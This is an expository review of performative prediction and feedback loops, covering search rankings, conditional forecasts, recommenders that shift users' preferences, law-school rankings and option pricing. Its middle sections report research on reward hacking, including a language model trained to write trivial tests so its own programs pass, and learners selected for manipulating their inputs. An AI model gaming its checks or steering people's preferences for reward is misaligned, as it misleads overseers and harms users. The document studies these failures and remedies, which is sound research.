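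Whichever result stood first received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings they tried were close to performatively stable, so a search engine that judged its ranking by clicks alone would find support for any of them. The clicks still contained some information about relevance, because Google's own first choice received more clicks in the top position than other results did there.

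They designed the study with a competition case in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. To show how such a case could use their numbers, they imagined a rival site that gets 80% of its referrals from Google, 70% of them while it ranks in the top two. Using a 66% loss for the top position and a somewhat smaller loss for the second, they estimated that Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic. In the Commission's account, Google changed its ranking to benefit another of its businesses. That change would be an effect of Google owning both services, and the objective of finding relevant pages would not explain it.

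Random assignment makes this good evidence for the weak claim, at least for clicks. It is weaker evidence about lasting change. The researchers recruited participants personally or by email, and the analysis assumes that rearranging one search does not affect behaviour in the next. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), based on a large field experiment, warns that standard short-term tests miss the later reactions of both users and the recommender. A longer version of the search study could have looked for such reactions, but the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems lists the experiment as stopped. Measuring power also cannot test the directional claim by itself, because it shows how far the company can move people, not which way its objective would move them.

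### Conditional forecasts

If a forecast affects the world only because somebody acts on it, the forecaster can predict the outcome of each possible action. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, illustrate this with a simplified epidemic. Policymakers order social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. There will be few cases with distancing and many without it. A forecast above one half therefore prevents the outbreak and a lower one lets it happen, so no single number can be right.

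A conditional forecast can be correct even when people act on it. Suppose a forecaster announces that there will be many cases of a disease without distancing and few with it. Policymakers choose distancing, and few people fall ill. The forecast was correct, and it would also have been correct if they had chosen otherwise.

Boeken and colleagues' condition for this to work is that, once the action is known, the forecast carries no further information about the outcome. This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. If we know only which variables influence which, no weaker condition guarantees that a correct forecast exists. Real epidemics can easily violate this condition, because frightened people may stay at home after hearing the forecast, whatever the government orders. The number of cases without official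 distancing would then still depend on the forecast.

Even when the condition holds, the usual ways of rewarding accuracy can encourage a forecaster to mislead. Suppose the true chance of a large outbreak is 30% with distancing and 99% without it, and the forecaster receives a penalty equal to the squared error of her forecast for whichever action policymakers choose. If she is honest, they choose distancing and her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If she says an outbreak is certain with distancing and 99% likely without it, they choose not to distance, and her expected penalty falls to about 0.01 because the worse outcome is easier to predict. Nobody can check her false forecast, because policymakers never take the action it describes.

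Boeken and colleagues offer two repairs. The first rewards the forecaster partly according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, so that the forecaster gains nothing by provoking a bad decision. This requires somebody to quantify how good the outcome was, which brings back the problem of incomplete proxies. The second replaces the usual score with an unbiased estimate of how far the forecast is from the actual distribution of outcomes.

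A correct forecast can also do harm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as forecast. Other models predict whether a discharged patient will soon return. A high predicted risk may lead staff to arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient well, so the forecast turns out wrong. An audit based only on accuracy would favour the model that contributed to a death over the one that prevented a readmission.

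Conditional forecasts would help here by separating the risk of death with treatment from the risk without it. But if a hospital always withdraws treatment above a certain predicted risk, its records contain no treated patients in that range to compare with the untreated ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that researchers can estimate a prediction's effect from records under some conditions, for example if the deployed model included suitable randomness. They also stress that the organisation has to store each prediction alongside the outcome, because otherwise nobody can later separate the prediction's influence from that of the characteristics the model used to make it.

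### The institutional objection

In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) object to the whole approach of research on performative prediction. They have worked on models for governments, and they argue that this research treats a model's influence as a technical problem to solve, when influence is normal for any model that an institution uses. They call for "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking". When a prosecutor's office scores cases by how likely they are to succeed, the scores affect which witnesses the staff interview and which evidence they analyse. The office, its staff and its cases change together, so the best model now may not be the best later. De Unánue and Sobrino would compare a model with what the office did before, and have those with a stake in the outcome choose the objective and keep revising it.

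A stable point describes where retraining leads without endorsing the result, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber. Their survey also treats power as the source of performativity and considers how the people being predicted might use that power themselves. In one result, a group coordinates changes to its data so that a company's model learns an association that suits the group. If 1% of participants add a marker found in only one in 10,000 ordinary records, and the company fits its data perfectly, the strategy works at least 99% of the time.

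De Unánue and Sobrino also rely on the theory of performative prediction more than their slogan suggests. To evaluate a model whose deployment invalidates its evaluation, they propose combining performative stability with continuous monitoring and institutions that have the authority to change the objective. They also propose extending the theory's mathematics to institutions, including the unequal power between platforms and users.

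This reply answers only part of the objection. In the basic theory, the distribution map has no memory, so deploying the same model always produces the same data. But an office that has dismissed its experienced investigators because a model seemed to make them unnecessary will not return to its old results when it switches the model off. Several researchers have added memory to the theory, and Farina and Perdomo's result covers data that depend on every model deployed so far. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge a deeper omission: their framework does not adequately capture Hacking's looping effect, in which the categories themselves change.

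The theory also takes the loss function as given. Fybish and Susnjak report a disagreement over whether designers should counteract a model's influence or use it for good ends. A school that wants its warnings about struggling pupils to prove false has chosen to use it. Performative prediction can help such a school estimate the effects of each choice. In the video example, it shows that a forecast of 22 would have a lower error than 20 and that viewers would watch for an extra minute each evening, but the squared error does not measure whether they would be better off.

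## Do systems learn to change people, and can that incentive be removed?

In the earlier video example, retraining only fitted the latest average viewing time, but that average doubled as a side effect. Viewing could also rise because a service's training favours models that change viewers. Designers could not tell these two cases apart from viewing figures alone, but the cases need different fixes. Designers can change the training to remove a reward for influence, but removing that reward does nothing about influence that was never rewarded.

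Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, gave the name "auto-induced distributional shift" to any change in a system's input data that the system's own outputs cause. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. But they worried that a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks could raise its score by causing a shift, for example by driving away its less predictable readers.

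They also separate several ideas about a system's incentives that people confuse. An incentive to change readers is *present* if changing them would raise the score. It is *revealed* if the training method would learn to change them, given enough data and capacity, and *hidden* if it would not. A system may fail to *pursue* even a revealed incentive, for instance because driving readers away is too hard to learn. Engineers already hide some incentives on purpose. For example, a model would do better on its final test if it had memorised the answers, so they keep the test questions out of the training data.

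### A test with a loophole

To find out which training methods reveal the incentive, Krueger and colleagues built a minimal prediction problem. In each round, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first normally has a variance of σ², but it is exactly zero if the learner's prediction for the second number in the previous round was above 0.5.

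Suppose σ² = 1. The intended solution is to always predict zero for both numbers, which gives an average error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. The loophole is to predict slightly more than 0.5 for the second number. This adds about 0.25 to its error but removes all the error on the first number in the next round, so the average falls to about 1.25.

Ordinary gradient descent passed the test. The incentive was present but hidden, because gradient descent adjusts the predictions after each round to reduce that round's error, without counting the effect on the next round. On average, the adjustments therefore move the second prediction back towards zero.

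Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a technique for tuning many learners at once. At regular intervals it ranks the learners by their latest error, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. A learner whose second prediction happens to be above 0.5 tends to have a low error, so the procedure copies it. With large populations, the learners often ended up using the loophole, even though the error measure had not changed.

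A second test gave similar results for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions. An agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point in the current round but loses a full point in the next. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current round, so the agent should always defect. It did so without population-based training, but agents often learned to cooperate with their future selves when the researchers added this outer layer of selection.

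This is partly because selection works over a longer period than the learning it supervises. But cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, and so has a good score when selection happens. They found that the same correlation affected Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, even without an outer layer. The Q-learning agent mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only after the researchers set starting conditions that favoured cooperation.

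Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment. If a learner gives up present accuracy to make its environment easier, the next learner in that environment gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage over it. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners trained without selection. The exception was small populations with very frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

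### A simulated news service

The larger experiment simulates a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users are guaranteed to change because the simulation assumes that showing a user type an article always increases its interest in that article's topic, and that user types visit more often the more the top article interests them. A small neural network learns to predict which article each user will choose.

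Population-based training made the network accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, all the users were usually of a single type. Population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only among learners that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level it caused less, which suggests that only fairly good predictors can benefit from shifts in their users.

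Context swapping made no significant difference here to how fast or how far users changed under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit this environment because the copies diverge as their audiences change, so the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another. A remedy that depends on interchangeable environments would have the same problem with real audiences, which differ from the start.

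The simulation shows that a selection step can increase how much recommenders change users without anyone altering the objective. A company also applies a selection step when it keeps whichever recommender does best in live trials, like the video service that kept its forecast of 22 minutes. It could get the same result if the trials lasted long enough for users to change. The simulation cannot show how much recommenders change real people, because its designers wrote the change into the rules.

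This gives a possible mechanism for the directional claim but counts somewhat against the strong claim. Different training procedures produced different audiences with the same accuracy score, in a simulation that had no owners or laws to explain the difference.

### When the judge can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system would still have an incentive to change people if designers replaced clicks, a crude proxy, with people's own judgement of each recommendation. This is because the system can change how people judge.

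The usual mathematical model scores everything the system does with one fixed reward function. In theirs, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the system's actions can change. Their main example is Bob, who at first dislikes conspiracy theories. The first time the system shows him one, the action scores −100 by his original preferences and turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Each time it shows him another, the action scores +100 by his new preferences.

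Suppose a system maximises the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur, and doing nothing scores zero. Pushing conspiracies at every step gives a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps is to push them at every step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly have this kind of objective, because they add up clicks over time and each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

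The arithmetic generalises easily. If changing someone costs C once and gains g in every later step, it pays over a horizon of H steps when

(H − 1)g > C.

If each later reaction gained 1 instead of 100, changing Bob would increase the total reward only over a horizon longer than 101 steps. Many systems have no fixed end and instead discount the future, counting a reward t steps away at γᵗ of its value, where γ is between 0 and 1. Bob's first reaction loses 100 and the later ones add a total of 100γ/(1 − γ), so changing him increases the total reward if γ is above one half. If each later reaction gained only 1, γ would have to exceed about 0.99.

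Carroll and colleagues prove a broader version of this result for models in which a person can move from one state of mind to a second but cannot return. If the person's long-run average reward after the change can exceed the highest average possible without it, the change is optimal over a long enough horizon.

An obvious fix is to judge every outcome by the preferences Bob had at the start, so that the system has no reason to convert him. But if the designers first meet Bob after his conversion, the same rule makes it optimal to keep showing him conspiracies. If he later lost interest by chance, the system would do best to win him back. Collecting his preferences again every month may not help, since a Bob who has been kept a conspiracy theorist will keep asking for more. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, and give a more ordinary example of a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's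 preferences while he still endorses unhealthy habits of thought.

Optimising for someone's initial preferences can even give a system an incentive to change those preferences. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate it if he became one. A system that optimises for his original ambition persuades him to write and keeps encouraging him, even though he now rates every step at −10.

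The calculation for Bob would be identical if the conspiracy videos were piano lessons that he loathed at first and came to love, but most people would reverse their verdict on it. An objective based only on that calculation therefore can't forbid his conversion without also forbidding the lessons. Carroll and colleagues accept that the formal structure of a case is sometimes not enough to tell which influence is desirable.

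### Eight objectives

They compare eight ways to decide whose judgement should count, and find a case where each goes wrong.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Favours moving her towards preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores her earlier objections, so even one push at Bob is optimal |
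| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in her first preferences, or make her miserable in their service |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Gives up on improving her natural development, and can still push her away from it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with her preferences held to their natural course | May permit little beyond inaction |
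| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Still favours influence that pays at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody has declared correct | Requires that declaration, and can still move her away from those preferences |
| ParetoUD | Every version of herself she could become | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |

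ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), their own proposal, accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without becoming worse for another. A reading tutor might pass if the child and the reader they become would both welcome it. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because his original self objects to every push.

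These very small examples prove that no objective on the list is safe in every situation, but not how often any of them fails in practice. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat people who change. Their analysis also assumes that designers know every reward function and how it changes. Dropping that assumption would make the designers' task harder, so it would not help defend the objectives.

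Several entries depend on knowing what a person would have become without the system. People who have not installed a new app give some indication, but it is hard to say what the comparison means for a search engine that nearly everybody has used since childhood.

Later work looks for a more practical alternative to banning influence. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that designers need to know why someone's answers changed. They should usually update the system if she reached a considered view after weighing the information, but use methods that tolerate noise if her answers merely fluctuate. The same change in answers can call for either treatment, so recording only preferences is not enough.

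*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring how far a system shifts a person's preferences at each step, capping each shift at δ_max and limiting the total over a set period to a budget, B. Without the budget, a system could stay under the step limit and still move someone a long way through many small shifts. With a step limit of 1 and a budget of 10, for example, ten shifts of the maximum size would use up the budget. However, the limits apply equally to good and bad influences, such as piano lessons and conspiracy videos, and the paper acknowledges that the right baseline for measuring change depends on a person's culture and stage of development.

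### Cutting the path

Another approach leaves open what people ought to prefer and tries to remove the system's incentive to change their preferences. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, begin with a diagram that has an arrow from one thing to another whenever the first directly affects the second. For a recommender, arrows run from the choice of posts to the user's opinions and to her clicks, and from her opinions to her clicks.

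Under their test, the diagram allows an incentive to control something if, and only if, a path of arrows leads from the system's decision, through that thing, to the system's reward. The user's later opinions lie on such a path, but her opinions before she opened the app do not, because no arrow runs to them from the decision. Without a path, no control incentive of this kind can exist, whatever the numbers. A path makes the incentive possible, but whether it exists depends on the numbers, and the diagram does not show how strong it would be.

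In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the test finds incentives that may be present but does not show whether training reveals them. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction and counts an incentive as affecting an agent only if it enters the agent's decision problem, however people describe the incentive.

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the recommender's incentive to change users' opinions by rewarding it for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. A separately trained model estimates whether a user with her original opinions would click on each post. The recommender's reward is that estimate, so changing her opinions doesn't increase it. The prediction must exclude the effect of earlier posts, which the designers might achieve by training the model on posts shown one at a time.

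Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a general method. They call part of the world delicate if it is both hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately, and suggest a person's political beliefs as an example. Designers divide the world into delicate and ordinary parts, then score each action as if the delicate part had followed a default course. Writing U for the total reward and Z for the delicate state, the two scores for an action *a* are

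ordinary score = U(*a*, Z after *a*)

path-specific score = U(*a*, Z after the default action).

In their example, an agent is walking to fetch an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route would give 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets 10. The path-specific score treats the person as still blocking the path whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long route for 1.

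This differs from an instruction to keep the delicate state unchanged. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the newly open short path, because it still responds to changes it didn't cause. Farquhar and his co-authors regard that as desirable flexibility in many settings. The method is also a weak safeguard, since an agent with no incentive to influence where the person stands has no reason to push anyone in or pull anyone out. Similarly, if friends converted Bob to conspiracy theories, a recommender scored with his current preferences held fixed would start to recommend them to him.

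Designers have to choose a default course for the delicate state. They can simulate what would have happened under a trusted policy, use a rule for how the state usually develops, or hold it at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, treating users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as something the system could influence. They changed only the selection step, so that it scored each learner as if users' interests had followed the default course.

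Across 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in interests. Accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping reduced drift early on by slowing learning, but it eventually made the recommender more accurate, and by the end interests had drifted further than with no remedy.

### What the method assumes

None of the versions stopped the drift. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations caused more because they repeated the same topics. Training no longer rewarded the change in interests, but most of the mechanism that produced it remained.

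The method is therefore safe only if unintended effects on the delicate state are mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call such a state stable, in a different sense from the stable points of performative prediction. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens under precise pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people keep thinking for themselves while many others try to persuade them. This could fail if the content that most interests a user, given her present views, also happens to radicalise her. The recommender would then radicalise her even though it has no incentive to do so.

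Some theoretical work supports a limited kind of stability. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who use a recommender less when their opinions start to drift, which can restrain it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) finds that users who try to train an engagement algorithm to serve their real interests succeed only if they look far enough ahead. Both results depend heavily on users noticing what is happening or planning against it.

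The method also assumes that the designers can calculate the score. Suppose a recommended post leads a reader to follow a new account, which supplies posts she clicks on and also changes her opinions. The designers want the score to count clicks that come from the new posts, but not clicks that come from her changed opinions. They would need to know how often she would click if she followed the account but her opinions developed as though she had never heard of it. No experiment can measure this, because it would have to put her in both situations at once.

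Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments cannot identify these quantities for effects that last longer than one time step. A simulator can calculate them because a programmer can take the opinions from one run and insert them into another, but the accuracy of the results depends on how realistically the simulator models people.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes using records of past interactions to train a model of how users' preferences tend to change. The model then predicts how preferences would change under a recommender that has not been deployed. If the predicted shift looked bad, designers could reject the recommender before deployment or penalise it during training. However, records made under old recommenders may be of little use for predicting the effects of a new one that shows people very different things.

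Even the ordinary effect of a new recommender is hard to measure. Companies usually give it to a small share of users and compare them with the rest. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) reports evidence from real experiments that this comparison misjudges the effect of full deployment, because the system keeps adapting to conditions in which most users still have the old version. A trial could therefore mislead designers about how much a recommender changes people, even before they take on the harder task of separating acceptable paths of change from unacceptable ones.

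Before calculating anything, designers also need a correct diagram, and it is often unclear how to divide minds and habits into boxes with arrows between them. They must then decide which boxes are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. In the simulation, they treated loyalty as ordinary because they thought a good service may fairly earn it. Someone worried about compulsive use might treat it as delicate.

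### Shorter horizons

The system gains from converting Bob only when reward is counted over more than two steps, so designers might remove the incentive by training the system over a shorter horizon. Carroll and colleagues find that lengthening the horizon has three effects. It makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps. It also gives the system more time to make up an initial loss of reward, as in Bob's case. But it can discourage influence too, because the system then takes into account any reward that the influence loses later.

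Clickbait shows the third effect. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the service less later. A system that counts only the next click should choose that headline every time, while one that counts a month of clicks may not. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. No single horizon handles both cases, since lengthening it to protect readers from clickbait may also make converting Bob worthwhile.

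*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that chatbots have a related problem. The human preferences used in RLHF usually come from a single session, so they favour what feels supportive at the time over what helps in the longer run.

Setting a short horizon may also fail to produce short-sighted behaviour. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma counted only the current round, yet many of them still learned through selection to invest in the next one. There is better evidence that a short horizon works when training has no such outer selection process. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to gather information under different rewards. Those rewarded at each step acted most like a one-step-ahead rule, while those rewarded for the final outcome acted most like a full planner.

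*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a training method meant to keep the safety of a short horizon without making the agent short-sighted. Training maximises only the reward for the current step, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent can therefore learn far-sighted plans if the overseer can recognise their value in advance. By the graph test, the agent still has an incentive to control the current step's result and the overseer's approval, but not later states or rewards.

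They tested this on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, with a two-step programming task. Gemini first wrote tests that a program should pass, and a second model scored whether each test was valid and correct. Gemini then wrote the program and was rewarded for passing its own tests. The tests play much the same role as Bob's preferences, because the system influences the standard by which it is then judged.

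Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for writing a program that passed the tests also trained the step in which the model wrote those tests. The model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high measured reward but did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the scores came from the same sources, but the programming reward did not affect the test-writing step. The model earned less measured reward and wrote better programs.

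A second task shows that this protection is easily lost. The model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision. Ordinary training produced summaries whose tone revealed the applicant's nationality, while MONA's did not. But when the researchers scored each summary by the result a fixed decision-maker reached from it, rather than by the overseer's opinion, the tone revealed nationality again. By the same reasoning, a recommender would regain an incentive to change users' opinions if the overseer's approval were based on how users later behaved.

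MONA cannot remove influence that is rewarded within one step, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give flattery by chatbots as an example. MONA may also rule out good strategies that overseers fail to appreciate. The researchers cite AlphaGo's 37th move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. For these reasons, and because the risks from systems in early 2025 were limited, they advised developers to rely on better monitoring at that time. Neither language-model task involved changing a person, so the results support the mechanism but do not show that it would protect people's preferences.

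Some designers want the incentive that these methods remove. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) trains a dialogue agent by simulating how the conversation might continue after each reply and rewarding the agent for the estimated state the user reaches. Simulating two turns ahead worked best, because a shorter horizon missed delayed effects and a longer one added noise from the intervening turns. An agent meant to comfort people has to affect how they feel, so removing the incentive would defeat its purpose. Its safety depends on whether the estimated state is a good proxy for the user's welfare.

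### Evidence from a working recommender

Most of this theory concerns simulated people. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, the field experiment mentioned earlier, studied a live short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform gave a higher ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. to brief videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. It compared this group with users who did not get the boost.

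Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the group that received the reminders, and overall use rose by 2.18%. Part of the increase lasted for several weeks after the campaign ended and the reminders lost their special ranking. The researchers' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The campaign supplied the missing data, and later updates to the recommender gave related videos more weight.

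On this account, the recommender learned a taste that users already had rather than steering them towards a new one. The changes in users' feeds after the campaign support that reading. The distinction may have made little difference to users' sleep. The system optimised engagement, so it used a message about going to bed to learn how to keep people watching, and it did this without any incentive to change their preferences.

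The result also makes it harder to choose a default course. Before the campaign, users' records understated their interest in celebrities because the recommender had rarely shown them any. A designer who kept preferences as those records showed them would have preserved that underestimate.

*Understanding or Manipulation* (2024) points out that a recommender can also raise engagement by exploiting its users' weaknesses. Random assignment showed that the sleep campaign caused the extra use, but could not by itself show whether a recommender's training had favoured changing people.

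An experiment could test that more directly by comparing two recommenders, one chosen for its clicks on the first day and the other for its clicks over several months. Engineers would give each to a random group of users, and later move everyone to the same neutral feed. If the second group's tastes had shifted further towards whatever earns clicks, and stayed there, the longer selection period would be the likely cause. If both groups had shifted equally, shortening the period would not have protected them.

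## How do institutions reorganise around a measure?

A recommender can change what its users watch within weeks. Institutions usually adapt to a measure more slowly, but the jobs, budgets and rules they build around it can outlast any particular model. They often adapt in a loop, which starts when an organisation adopts a score and people begin to base decisions on it. Those affected change their behaviour to improve their scores, as publishers and political parties have done with social media feeds. Organisations then hire staff and set aside money to improve scores, and the next round of data includes the effects of all these changes.

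Such a loop can form without anyone gaming the model. De Unánue and Sobrino mention a system that predicts which HIV patients will drop out of care. Staff contact the patients most at risk, and the next version of the model learns from records that include the effects of this contact.

### Law-school rankings

The magazine U.S. News & World Report publishes an annual ranking of American law schools. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Espeland and Sauder interviewed law-school staff about how they responded to it. "Reactivity" is the sociologists' term for people changing their behaviour because somebody is measuring them.

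Reputation surveys made up 40% of the ranking formula, and new students' median admission-test score made up another 12.5%. Schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores. Careers staff spent more time tracking down graduates to confirm that they had jobs, which left less time to advise students. Schools sent brochures to the academics who filled in the reputation surveys. Some put applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, because the formula counted only full-time students' scores.

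Espeland and Sauder describe two mechanisms behind these changes. One is commensuration, turning different qualities into amounts on a single scale. A school that trains public defenders for its region and a school that trains corporate lawyers are hard to compare, but a ranking might place them 40th and 60th. The other mechanism is Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. Many schools had such similar totals that trivial differences could separate them by several places. Applicants treated these gaps in rank as meaningful and chose the higher-ranked school, so the following year its students did have better scores. Respondents to the reputation surveys knew little about most schools and relied partly on earlier rankings, so a school's old rank helped determine its new one.

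This is good evidence for the directional claim, because the schools changed the things the formula counted and staff said the rankings were the reason. Interviews cannot show how large the changes were, or how much of them would have happened anyway. The pressure reached both state and private schools, which gives the strong claim some support, but these schools shared a country, an accrediting body and one dominant ranking.

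Changing the formula did not end the gaming. GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), an article about Espeland and Sauder's later book, reports that U.S. News and the American Bar Association tightened their rules on graduate employment, so that a job in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as one in a law firm. Sauder was not optimistic about such changes, calling the process "a continual game" in which people find a way round each improvement.

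### When does a score produce real improvement?

A law school can raise its median test score by outbidding another school for the same applicants, without any student learning more. Other measures are harder to raise without improving something. Computer scientists study this difference under the name "strategic classification".

In the standard set-up, an institution announces a rule, f, that gives a reward f(x) to anyone with features x. A person can change her features from x to x′ at a cost of c(x, x′), so she chooses the x′ that makes

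f(x′) − c(x, x′)

as large as possible. The institution tries to choose a rule that will still select the right people after everybody has adjusted to it. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model of loan applicants, every adjustment was fake. More generally, some ways of raising a score also improve what the score stands for.

Suppose a college admits anyone who scores at least 70 on a test. An hour of study raises an applicant's skill and her score by 1 point each. An hour of coaching in exam technique raises her score by 2 points but doesn't raise her skill. An applicant who would score 60 can reach 70 with 10 hours of study or 5 hours of coaching, so she chooses coaching. If the college raises the pass mark to 80 to allow for coaching, she takes 10 hours of it and still gets in. An applicant who would score 75 without coaching, and can't afford any, now fails unless she finds time to study.

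The college could instead add a practical exercise on which an hour of study earns 1 point and coaching earns nothing. If the exercise counts w times as much as the test, an hour of study adds 1 + w to the total and an hour of coaching still adds 2, so study is the better use of time when w is above 1. But if coaches learn tricks for the exercise too, worth 2 points an hour, coaching adds 2 + 2w. That is more than study adds at any weight, so the college has to find a new measure.

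A score encourages improvement when improving is the easiest way to raise it. People move towards the easiest behaviour that the objective rewards, which may not be the behaviour its designers had in mind.

### Option prices and the Black–Scholes formula

In financial markets, people reorganised around a theory and, for a time, made it more accurate. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed "strike" price. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a method for calculating what an option should cost. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, argues that the method changed the market in ways that made the method's predictions more accurate.

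The formula uses the share price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility, which measures how much its price fluctuates. Traders can look up everything except future volatility, but they can work backwards from an option's market price to find the volatility it implies. If the formula is right, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should imply the same volatility.

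Suppose a share costs $100, the interest rate is zero, and two options to buy the share have a year left. The option with a strike price of $100 sells for $7.97, which implies a volatility of 20% under the Black-Scholes formula. The option with a strike price of $110 sells for $5.04, which implies 22%, but at 20% it would be worth only $4.29. A trader who trusts the formula sells the second option and buys the first to offset some of the risk. If enough traders do the same, the price of the second falls and the price of the first rises until both imply the same volatility, so the prices come to fit the formula because traders used it.

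When an organised options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, its prices fitted the Black-Scholes option-pricing formula poorly. By the second half of the 1970s, the differences were too small to matter economically. Fischer Black had started a service that sold sheets of theoretical prices, and traders used them to find options that were overpriced or underpriced.

The market's rules also moved closer to the formula's assumptions, which included trading at no cost and unlimited borrowing at the lowest interest rate, and were very unrealistic in 1973. MacKenzie attributes part of the change to technology and to economists who campaigned for free markets, and part to the theory. For example, American rules limited the use of borrowed money to buy shares, but came to exempt options dealers who held shares in roughly the proportion given by the theory. The exchange's lawyer recalled that the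 theory also made options respectable, and that he never again heard anyone call them gambling. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, conclude that the theory succeeded because markets changed to fit it, but that its power to change them has limits.

The theory's limits became clear on 19 October 1987, when American share prices fell sharply in a single day. Under its assumptions about price movements, the chance of such a fall was about 1 in 10¹⁶⁰. An article republished by Today in the Markets suggests that portfolio insurance, one use of the theory, probably made the fall worse. Portfolio insurance imitated an option to sell at a preset price by selling more and more share-index futures (contracts tied to the level of the market) as prices fell. This was sensible for a few investors but dangerous when many did it at once. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity*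 gives the crash as its main example of a model whose use undermines its own assumptions. Since the crash, options with different strike prices have implied different volatilities, a pattern that traders call the volatility skew.

MacKenzie argues that if the formula had simply been correct and traders had taken a few years to learn it, prices would not have departed from it after 1987. This alone is not conclusive, because traders may have learned from the crash that large falls were more likely than the formula assumed. But he also cites evidence that this would not fully explain the size of the skew.

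*Option Markets Implied Volatility* (Mixon, 2009) gives the formula a smaller role. Mixon finds that traders were already valuing and hedging options in similar ways before 1973, and that the new exchanges directly caused the growth in trading while the models supported it. Even in MacKenzie's account, regulators and the exchange caused much of the change. The case therefore supports the weak claim better than the strong one.

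### Predictive policing

Police departments have used software to forecast where crimes will happen and decide where to send patrols. PredPol, the best-known system, used a method adapted from earthquake models. Each recorded crime temporarily raised the forecast for its area, just as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. But officers can only discover crimes in places they visit, so a forecast affects which crimes enter the records.

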